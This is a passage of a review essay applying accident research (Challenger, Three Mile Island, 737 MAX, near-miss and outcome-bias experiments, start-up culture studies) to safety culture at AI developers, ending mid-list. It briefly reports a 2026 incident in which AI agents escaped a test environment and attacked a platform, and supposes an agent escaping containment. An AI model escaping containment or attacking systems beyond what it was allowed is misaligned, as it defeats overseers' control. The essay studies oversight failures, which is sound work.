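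NASA's procedures required staff to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes this reversal to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. Vaughan agrees that the schedule mattered but also points to NASA's insistence on numbers. This usually protected the crew because it applied to people who wanted to launch, but that night managers applied it to engineers who wanted to wait, and the engineers' professional unease did not count as evidence. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature with seal damage across all the launches and found a clear link. The data had been available before the meeting, but nobody had charted it.

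### Did managers knowingly trade safety for gain?

Vaughan began with a simpler explanation. She told Columbia Magazine that, from the official report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". In what scholars call the amoral calculator model, managers break a rule when they expect to gain more than they would lose through penalties. In the standard example, Ford valued a human life at $200,000 in a memo about a flaw in its Pinto car, calculated that a redesign would cost far more than the accidents, and went on making the car.

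In the thirteenth month of her research, Vaughan checked three of the most controversial rule violations that the presidential commission had attributed to NASA managers and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and eventually concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct.

Compliance with the rules is good evidence against misconduct, but weaker evidence that managers didn't knowingly accept extra danger to keep to a schedule, since they could do that while following every procedure. The expectations of the contractor's engineers are better evidence for Vaughan's view. All but one left the meeting expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. If the people arguing against the launch did not foresee a disaster, the managers who overruled them probably didn't either.

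Vaughan accepts that some managers calculate in this way. She cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Public bodies do not earn profits, however, so these cases are a poor guide to companies.

The threat of a fine may stop managers who know they are taking a forbidden risk, but it will do little to deter people who believe they are following the rules. Replacing those people may not help either, because their successors will face the same pressures. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off a fuel tank and punctured the shuttle's wing. As Sedlar and colleagues recount, foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before the accident.

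Vaughan's history also shows how competition can shape culture. To win funding from Congress, NASA's leaders had promised that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites on frequent flights. Engineers then learned to treat cost and schedule as part of ordinary technical judgement. By 1986, that habit could lead them to make a risky decision without anyone consciously choosing money over safety.

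### How much a clean record proves

A safe launch is evidence of safety, though weak, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

Suppose every launch carries the same chance of disaster, p, and the launches are independent of one another. The chance of n launches without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

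p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 launches without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14% per launch. For the 24 shuttle missions before Challenger, it is about 12%. A company would need about 300 accident-free launches to bring the limit down to 1%, which would take 30 years at ten launches a year. People in laboratory tests also tend to be reassured by near misses.

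The formula holds only if the risk stays constant. The risk changed for Challenger's last launch because the cold took the seals outside the range that engineers understood. It changes for AI developers because each new model is usually more capable than the last. A hypothetical developer whose first launch carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, with the risk growing by 30% at each launch, has about a 52% chance of completing 20 launches without a disaster. Its 21st launch would carry a 19% risk, above the 14% limit that its clean record seemed to set. Better safeguards could also make the risk fall over time, and a clean record would not show whether the risk was rising or falling.

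### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

In Vaughan's account, a more alert organisation might have avoided the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts both interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to another before anyone can intervene.

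On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the control room's instruments gave partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected but not for this combination, so they misjudged the reactor's condition when making decisions, and part of its core melted.

Other researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) summarise what these organisations have in common in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Their staff treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance as well as new work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to assign blame. They also check one another's work through overlapping responsibilities. From Perrow's point of view, these checks can add risk as well as reduce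 it, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can create new risks.

These two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow did not predict when an accident would happen, so a decade without one is weak evidence against his theory. Researchers who study reliability choose organisations partly for their clean records, so those records support their theory less than they seem to.

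In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the high-reliability view with Perrow's theory by studying the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the high-reliability view. But Sagan found a long series of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. His conclusion is still open to dispute, because none of those near misses became a nuclear disaster, and good organisation may be part of the reason.

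If Perrow's argument holds for AI, a better safety culture could make accidents rarer but could not make a sufficiently complex system safe. Developers would then have to decide whether to build some systems at all, as well as how carefully to test them. If the high-reliability researchers are right, two companies with equally capable models could face very different risks because one pays closer attention to small failures.

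### From shuttles and airliners to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues apply these histories to AI developers by looking for four mechanisms, each of which they find in at least one earlier accident: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They use Challenger mainly to illustrate the first two and Three Mile Island to illustrate structural secrecy. Operators at the plant had become used to handling minor faults informally, so information about the faults never reached the people who could have acted on it.

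The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, is a case of weak oversight. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design to compete with a new Airbus model. It added software called MCAS to correct the effect on handling, then gave the software more power over the aircraft while letting it depend on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled their engineers' concerns.

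Boeing is a poor example of drift without bad intentions. Barkett and colleagues write that its engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. That account is much closer to the amoral calculator model than anything Vaughan found at NASA.

The table separates the facts about AI companies that Barkett and colleagues document from the conclusions they draw.

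| Mechanism | What they document | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A few developers compete closely, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | Staff who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA |
| False assurance from prior success | Developers use benchmark scores as evidence of safety, although models that score well can still behave badly | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend |
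| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first | Warnings fail to reach the people who could act on them |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | Self-regulation will allow the same kind of failure as at Boeing |

The claim about the burden of proof has the least support. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for it, three of which appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any of today's leading models existed. OpenAI's written process reverses that burden by requiring staff to show that safeguards are adequate before the release of a highly capable model. But NASA's written process did the same, so a company's rules do not establish who carries the burden in an actual meeting.

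The resignations are also doubtful evidence of structural secrecy, in which a warning never reaches executives or loses its meaning on the way. Employees who leave because executives rejected their advice have usually delivered it, and their complaint is about the executives' priorities.

The evidence on oversight is stronger, because the developers' published policies confirm that they judge their own safeguards. "Erosion" is still a misleading word for this, since public oversight of AI is new and has recently grown with the laws in California and the European Union. The FAA, by contrast, was an established regulator that had come to trust the company it supervised.

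Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident shows that containment failed, but on its own it does not show that staff had gradually come to accept weak containment.

### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues object to treating culture as a device that a company can switch on. Their objection applies to a natural response to these histories, which is to tell AI companies to copy the habits of safer industries. They draw on the anthropologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for thinking of culture as something like an operating system. Their title refers to AUC, or "area under the curve", a common score for a model's performance on a test. They argue that a good score for one component is weak evidence of the safety of the whole system,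 which includes the people and incentives around it.

In their account, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, and may, for example, allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. Whether that protects anyone depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss when junior staff raise the alarm. At NASA, engineers were free to object, but nobody had agreed in advance that their objection would stop the launch. OpenAI's internal advisers are in a similar position, since the chief executive can release a model without their approval.

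This also explains why appointing an official critic often fails. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect once the group knew the person was playing a part. Formal risk analysis can fail in the same way. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. Staff responded by changing the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

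Kroll and colleagues describe one practice that has worked in technology companies. Engineers who keep large online services running, at Google and elsewhere, use an "error budget", an agreed amount of downtime for each service. Once a service has used up its budget, its new features are delayed. Executives can usually override the rule, but a formal review must follow. Kroll and colleagues attribute the practice's success to leaders' prior commitment to reliability, which the budget turns into a rule that engineers can invoke.

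The method would be harder to apply to catastrophic risk. Services fail often enough for engineers to count the minutes of downtime, and customers complain at once. An AI developer that waited for disasters to use up a budget would react only after the harm was done. It would have to count smaller events instead, such as safeguards that fail in testing, and someone would have to decide which events to include.

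### Cases chosen because they failed

The three cases that Barkett and colleagues study all ended in disaster, so it is hard to tell whether drift caused the disasters or is simply common. If nine in ten organisations that do dangerous work let their standards drift, investigators would find drift before about nine in ten accidents, even if it had no effect on safety. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many organisations drifted without an accident and how many had an accident without drifting, and nobody has counted either group.

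Harmless drift seems to be common. Sedlar and colleagues cite research on the oil and gas industry suggesting that shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help firms meet their targets. Some shortcuts are sensible responses to badly designed procedures. Hospital staff who skip a faulty barcode scanner to give a patient medicine on time are breaking a rule, but the hospital may need to fix the scanner.

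Hindsight also biases accident histories, because a warning that looks obvious after an accident may have been one of hundreds at the time. Vaughan limited this bias by relying on documents that NASA staff wrote before the launch. However, those documents became public only because the shuttle was destroyed, and no comparable archive exists for a similar organisation that stayed safe.

A partial remedy is to follow the same organisation over time. Sedlar and colleagues describe 2013 work in which Robin Dillon and colleagues mapped the anomalies NASA recorded before and after each shuttle disaster. Reports declined over the missions leading up to both disasters. Dillon and colleagues think staff had stopped regarding some anomalies as worth reporting, though engineers may also have fixed some of the faults.

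Barkett and colleagues reply that they chose their cases because the records are unusually complete, and that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They argue that the mechanisms are widespread, citing Sedlar and colleagues' review of 33 studies, which they say found consistent evidence of "these dynamics" in every industry it examined.

The review by Sedlar and colleagues gives limited support to the mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues attribute to competitive pressure. Its studies were found by searching for terms such as "normalization of deviance", so nearly all of them were bound to discuss it. One person coded the texts, and nobody rated the quality of the research. Of the 33 studies, 21 relied on secondary data, and only one concerned nuclear power. The review identifies seven components of normalisation, including production pressure and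 a lack of negative consequences, but not structural secrecy or weak oversight. The 14 healthcare studies also fit poorly with competitive pressure as the cause, since medical staff often break rules to spare patients discomfort or to treat more of them. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and untested.

Barkett and colleagues accept that resignations and revised safety policies are as consistent with companies learning from experience as with companies drifting towards disaster. To distinguish the two without waiting for an accident, they propose looking at what prompts each change in a company's safety policy. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow rivals' launches would suggest drift. But both can happen at once. OpenAI, for example, began rewriting its framework soon after the July incident, while it was preparing to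 release Astra in a close race with its rivals.

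## Experiments on how people and groups judge risk

Experimenters can ask two groups to judge the same decision while changing a single detail, such as its outcome. Historians of accidents cannot make this comparison, because each case they study has only one outcome.

### Reassurance from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission. The manager was short of time, skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen described this scenario in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

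In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be at an angle to the sun that let it keep sending data. In the third, it was at the wrong angle, and NASA lost it. All three managers had made the same choices, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who lost the spacecraft quite differently.

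Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. On the sixth day they learned of a 95% chance of a severe storm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38% risk of losing the rover. Only one of the two groups also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the other.

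Some of that reassurance is reasonable. Suppose someone treats the 40% figure as if they had watched five storms, two of which wrecked the wheels. Three more storms without damage would lower the estimate to two in eight, or 25%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that it was not the main one. People with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure.

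If the same thing happens in a safety team's review meeting, the written estimate of expected harm could stay the same after a lucky escape while the people reading it become more willing to approve the next release. An auditor who checked only the written estimates would miss this change.

A near miss can lead people to take more or less risk afterwards, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which suggests resilience, took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened, which suggests vulnerability, took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

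Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment but can't reach the internet because a server happens to be down. If the chair opens the review by saying "nothing got out", the team will probably ask for fewer new safeguards than if the chair opens with what the agent would have reached had the server been running. The second opening is not always more accurate. If a second barrier stopped the agent as intended, the event is partly evidence that the defences work, so the team has to establish how much depended on luck.

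People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that predicted how individuals would respond to a near miss in a disaster scenario. If a company tends to hire and keep people who see near misses as signs of resilience, it could become bolder, as Schneider's theory of attraction and attrition suggests, but the study did not examine how people choose employers.

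The basic effect has recurred in several settings, but largely in the work of the same few researchers. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) ran four studies of his own and attributed the effect to base-rate neglect, the tendency to let the details of one case outweigh the general odds. His work is a useful second line of research, but not an independent replication of the original experiments.

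### Judging a decision by how it turned out

The spacecraft ratings partly reflect outcome bias, in which people rate a decision more favourably because it ended well, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases. In one, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. Success would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students read two versions of the case, placed well apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

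Participants rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated decisions that ended well 0.70 points higher than matching decisions that ended badly. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect of outcomes on ratings.

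Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one ending. They registered their main predictions before collecting data. When a physician had made the decision, participants rated it 1.81 on average if the patient lived and 0.45 if he died. When the patient had made the decision himself, they rated it 1.76 and 0.90. The effect size, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers), was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

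This is strong evidence that outcomes change ratings, but weaker evidence that people let them do so against their own principles. Baron and Hershey reported that the students they asked thought outcomes should not count, but most of the later participants thought they should. Only 44 said outcomes should not count, and they still rated successful decisions higher (d = 0.64), though the size of that effect is uncertain with so few people. Neither experiment included a group that saw no outcome, so they cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

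Baron and Hershey recognised that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, as they can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. Outcome bias occurs when the judge already has all the relevant information and still lets the result affect the evaluation.

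When a safety team reviews past releases, outcome bias would lead members to praise rushed tests if no incident followed and to criticise the same tests if one did. A team could measure this by asking some reviewers to grade the tests before they learn what happened after release.

### Groups that become more extreme

Release decisions pass through committees, and groups can accept more risk than their members would individually. James Stoner found this in a 1961 master's thesis at MIT, where he tested the common belief that groups are more cautious. He gave male management students 12 dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Each student privately chose the lowest chance of success at which he would advise taking the risk. The students then discussed the dilemmas in small groups and agreed on an answer to each. In general, the groups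 accepted worse odds than the average of their members' private answers.

Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem found the same shift among undergraduates of both sexes in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962). Students who answered twice without a discussion did not shift. Psychologists called the effect the "risky shift", but it turned out not to be a general rule. A few dilemmas reliably moved groups towards caution, and Stoner himself published experiments in 1968 showing shifts in both directions.

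Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already favoured, on risk and on other subjects. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. The liberal groups mostly became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative.

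One explanation for why discussion strengthens a group's initial leaning is that members of a group that leans towards release mostly think of arguments for release, and each hears some for the first time. Another is that people want to hold the group's favoured view at least as strongly as their colleagues do. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review, *Group Polarization*, found support for both, with a larger average effect for arguments (a correlation of about 0.75) than for comparison with others (about 0.44).

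Discussion should therefore make a safety committee more confident that a release is acceptable if its members already think it probably is, and more doubtful if they already have doubts. The direction of the shift depends on who sits on the committee and what evidence they have read beforehand. This shift also makes unanimous advice from a like-minded group weaker evidence than the same advice from people who wrote down their views separately.

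### Fairness with money at stake

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied a bias that may matter more in companies that pay staff in shares. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), they assigned students to opposite sides of a lawsuit based on a real case, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same documents, predicted what a judge would award and then tried to agree on a settlement. The students earned a bonus for accurate predictions, which gave them a reason to be honest, and lost money if they failed to settle.

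Some students learned which side they were on before reading the documents. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $18,600 higher than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When other students read the documents before learning their side, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. The difference suggests that much of the bias arises while people are reading and deciding what is important, before they start to argue.

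This would explain why asking people to be objective often does little. Asking students to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked better. In a later experiment, it reduced the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

In a review meeting, staff who would gain from a launch are likely to sincerely find ambiguous test results more reassuring than outsiders do. A researcher whose reputation depends on finding dangers could be biased the other way. The bias was visible in the lawsuit because the two sides had opposite interests and disagreed, but it may look like consensus when everyone in a meeting owns shares in the same company. A review team could easily test whether the remedy works there too by asking each member to list the weakest points in the case for release.

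### When more reported errors are a good sign

All of these experiments give people the facts, but in a real organisation somebody has to report them first, and fear can prevent that. Amy Edmondson examined this in a field study of eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She surveyed staff about their teams and compared their answers with the rate of drug errors investigators detected. That rate differed about tenfold between units.

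Units whose nurses described their managers and colleagues more favourably had higher detected error rates, although Edmondson had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. She concluded that these teams were probably more willing to discuss their mistakes. An observer who did not know the error rates or the survey results also found large differences in how openly the units talked about errors. Edmondson later called the relevant condition psychological safety, a shared belief that members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without being humiliated or punished.

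If one safety team has 20 failures in testing and reports 90% of them, while another has 40 and reports a quarter, their respective executives see 18 and 10. A manager who rewards the lower number would then be rewarding the team that had twice as many failures.

Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients who needed more drugs, and Edmondson did not assign managers to units at random. Madsen's work on two decades of unmanned NASA flights gives her interpretation some support. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA's emphasis on safety was low.

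If nobody raises concerns in a review meeting, testing may have gone well, or people may have kept their worries to themselves, as some AI company staff say they did. A company could find out which by planting a few known faults and counting how many its staff report.

### From volunteers to release decisions

Expertise gives only partial protection. NASA staff shared the students' generous view of the lucky manager. In an experiment for *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin again studied people who had escaped by chance. Specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters, like members of the public, bought less insurance after a near miss, and some bought none, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

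Seniority seems to help more with outcome bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested 181 doctors and medical students with simple bets, such as giving up a certain $10 for an even chance of $15 or nothing. Just under half rated winning bets more highly than comparable losing ones. On a scale where zero means no bias and 12 is the maximum, students averaged 1.8 and the most senior doctors 0.6. The difference on medical cases was similar but just missed statistical significance. Liaw and colleagues suggest that senior doctors may have learned from experience, or may be more confident and less willing to revise a first judgement. Such unwillingness would be dangerous in someone reviewing a new kind of AI model.

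A harder problem is that participants in the laboratory tasks knew the odds. The storm wrecked wheels 40% of the time and the operation killed 8% of patients, so researchers could tell when a good outcome had too much influence on their judgement. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a frontier model, so outsiders can't easily say when an uneventful release has reassured staff too much.

The experiments alone also do little to explain why one AI developer is more careful than another. If nearly everyone is prone to these biases, they should appear in every company. Culture would make a difference through routines that weaken or strengthen them, such as whether committee members record their views before a discussion. To test this, researchers could give safety staff at several developers the same invented release file, varying only whether it describes a near miss. They could then check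 whether the near miss's effect on judgments differs between companies by more than the participants' seniority would predict.

The experiments could not easily reproduce the stakes at an AI company. The students in the lawsuit experiment played for small sums in a single session, while an AI company's employee may own shares worth several years' salary and have spent a career arguing that the technology is safe enough to build. Larger rewards might make people more careful, because mistakes would also cost them more. But shares gain value soon after a successful launch, whereas a rare disaster may never happen, or may happen after the employee has sold the shares.

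## Field studies and surveys inside technology companies

Researchers cannot randomly assign real companies to different cultures, so field studies describe behaviour better than they establish its causes. Two groups of studies are relevant to technology companies. In one, sociologists asked start-up founders and chief executives how they meant to run their companies, then tracked who left and which firms survived. In the other, researchers interviewed employees whose job was to raise ethical concerns about their companies' products.

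### How long founders' assumptions last

James Baron and Michael Hannan founded the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies in 1994. With Diane Burton, they studied young Silicon Valley firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. Of the 376 firms they approached, 173 (46%) took part. The typical firm was six years old and had about 40 employees.

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, describe how the researchers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". They asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. Two researchers separately coded the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how the firm chose them and what kept their work on course. Of the 36 possible combinations, five stood out:

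| Model | What ties employees to the firm | How the firm chooses them | What keeps their work on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task at hand | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with the culture | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for a defined role | Formal procedures |
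| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task at hand | Direct supervision |

About a third of founders described the engineering model. The researchers also defaulted to it when an answer was unclear, which probably inflates its share. Another 30% described something that fitted none of the five models.

These models are about employment, but some of their assumptions could affect safety. A firm that trusts colleagues to keep one another in check has less reason to write down who may stop a launch than one that relies on formal procedures.

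Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the founder's model with the later chief executive's in 156 firms. The two fell into the same category in 94 firms (60%), but 48 of those fitted none of the five models at either time and may have changed a good deal. By a stricter count, 49% of all firms had changed in some respect. Of the 86 that began with one of the five models, 46 still had it.

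Founders' assumptions therefore lasted in roughly half of these firms, and more often where a founder was still in charge. Among the firms that supplied data on staff turnover, 57% of those led by a founder had kept the original model in every respect, compared with 23% of those led by someone else.

The founder's recollected model predicted how much management and administration a firm had by the mid-1990s, while the current chief executive's model did not. This is evidence against the possibility that founders adjusted their memories to fit what their firms had become, since the chief executive's model should then have been the better predictor. Personnel practices also seem to have followed from the founder's early choices, a process that *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) had traced in 100 of the firms.

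### What happened when firms changed their model

Usable figures on turnover came from 101 firms and covered 1991 to 1995. On average, 13% of employees left each year. Baron, Hannan and Burton related the square root of this rate to d, the number of respects (from 0 to 3) in which the current model differed from the founder's:

√turnover = 2.59 + 0.66 × d

The formula gives an annual turnover of about 7% in a firm that had changed nothing, 11% after one change, 15% after two and 21% after three. Baron and colleagues put the gap between no change and complete change at only 3.9 percentage points, but they calculated it by squaring the difference between the two roots. Squaring each root before subtracting, as the formula requires, gives about 14 points. The estimate for d hardly changed when they accounted for a firm's size, age, industry and funding.

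Differences of this size soon change who works in a company. After four years, 57% of an original group remain if 13% of staff leave each year, but fewer than 30% remain if 26% leave each year.

The people who left seem to have been mainly long-serving staff. With each additional change in the model, the share of staff who had joined in the past six months was about five percentage points higher, and the share who had stayed for at least five years was about five points lower, even among firms with similar recent turnover. Baron and colleagues had no records of individual departures, so they treat this as suggestive.

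Firms that replaced their chief executive lost more staff, but most of this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the firms' organisational model. Firms whose new chief executive kept the old model lost few extra staff. The processes that Schneider and Wildavsky described may therefore happen in sequence, with a new model prompting departures that then change the mix of people who make decisions.

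The finding also suggests caution in assuming that the senior safety staff who left OpenAI around the time of its July 2026 reorganisation did so because of a dispute over catastrophic risk. Long-serving employees left ordinary start-ups when the terms of work changed, without any such dispute. The loss of senior safety staff can still weaken safety, because they may be the only people who remember why the company adopted a particular precaution.

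### Whether changing a culture endangers the company

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. They counted a firm as a failure if it closed, disappeared without trace or was sold in circumstances that commentators described as a defeat. Firms that had changed their employment model were about three times as likely to fail in any given month as similar firms that had not. Hiring a chief executive from outside, without changing the model, made no clear difference. No firm founded on the commitment model failed, but there were only 11 of them.

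Of the firms that stayed independent, 42 later went public. Those that had changed their model were no less likely to do so, but if they had made the change under the same leadership, their market value then grew about 5% more slowly each month.

Financial trouble could explain both the change and the failure. Hannan said in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2007) that start-ups sometimes adopted tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. He based this on anecdotes from founders and chief executives. The researchers accounted for revenue and venture funding but not for how much cash a firm had left, so they may have missed firms that changed their model as a last resort when close to bankruptcy.

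Hannan and colleagues' best reply is that, among firms that went public, those that had changed their model were worth no less than the others on their first day of trading and fell behind only afterwards. If the change had been a symptom of existing weakness, investors should have noticed the weakness and paid less from the start. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only to firms healthy enough to sell shares, which are the least likely to have changed their model in desperation.

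If the result holds for AI developers, competition cannot change a company's habits quickly or without disruption. A cautious company that tried to imitate a bolder rival might lose its most experienced staff and its shared understanding of how to work, which gives its leaders a commercial reason to leave the culture alone. A careless company that tried to become careful would face the same risk. However, today's leading developers are far larger than a 40-person start-up and have much more money, so they can probably survive disruption that would have put a firm in the Stanford sample out of business.

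### How companies absorbed their ethics staff

In the late 2010s, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 American election, large technology companies began to hire people to oversee ethics. Three teams of researchers interviewed these employees and published their findings between 2019 and 2023, before OpenAI had a preparedness framework. The interviewees mostly raised concerns about issues such as bias and privacy, so the studies record how companies treated an earlier kind of internal critic.

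For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and observed meetings and industry events. They argue that three beliefs already common in Silicon Valley shaped ethics work: that talented people are the best judges of any problem, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics staff who wanted engineers to cooperate offered them checklists and software tools, which suited all three beliefs. The researchers see a risk that a team that has completed the checklist will think it has dealt with the ethics.

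Staff beliefs about the market make it harder to compare the influence of culture with that of competition. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics staff often limited their own proposals to what they thought the market would allow. One executive told them that a company which followed rules its rivals ignored would be at a disadvantage. To an outsider, competition would seem to have determined such a company's decisions, even if customers and investors would have accepted more caution. The staff's estimate of what the market will allow is partly cultural, because newcomers learn it from their colleagues.

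Metcalf and colleagues also compared technology companies with NASA before the Challenger accident. NASA at least had a clear list of losses it would not tolerate, such as the death of a crew, but technology companies had no formal equivalent. That criticism is weaker now that AI developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI's thresholds do not specify a maximum probability of harm.

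Metcalf and colleagues also describe a "blinkered isomorphism" among companies, which copy one another's precautions against famous failures and end up with the same blind spots. This happens because firms rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so their competitors learn mainly from public scandals. A developer that sets its testing standard by watching its rivals would see what they release but little of what they hold back, and could overestimate the industry's tolerance for risk. Disclosures such as OpenAI's published account of its pauses in August 2026 would correct this impression.

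### Staff with responsibility and little authority

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked on responsible AI by themselves, and 11 did the work in their own time, outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to deploy.

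Most interviewees described organisations that acted in response to bad publicity or legal pressure, which resembles the sequential attention that Cyert and March described. Some interviewees had learned to use this tendency, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. A few organisations had already set up regular reviews rather than waiting for a scandal, so companies facing broadly similar publicity behaved differently. Rakova and colleagues did not measure how much pressure each company was under, so it is unclear whether the more active ones had different cultures or just more to lose.

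For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Product teams were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but without support from senior leaders, the ethics staff lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out.

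Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its staff do. They also use the word when staff follow the policy but it does little to achieve its purpose. An AI developer would show the first kind of decoupling if it promised expert testing but skipped it before a launch. It would show the second if it ran every promised test but the tests could not detect dangerous behaviour. An audit that checked only for compliance would detect just the first kind.

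Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors, 80% of whom said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations each auditor made, since a company may have good reason to reject one recommendation in twenty.

They identify three obstacles, and each has a counterpart in today's safety teams:

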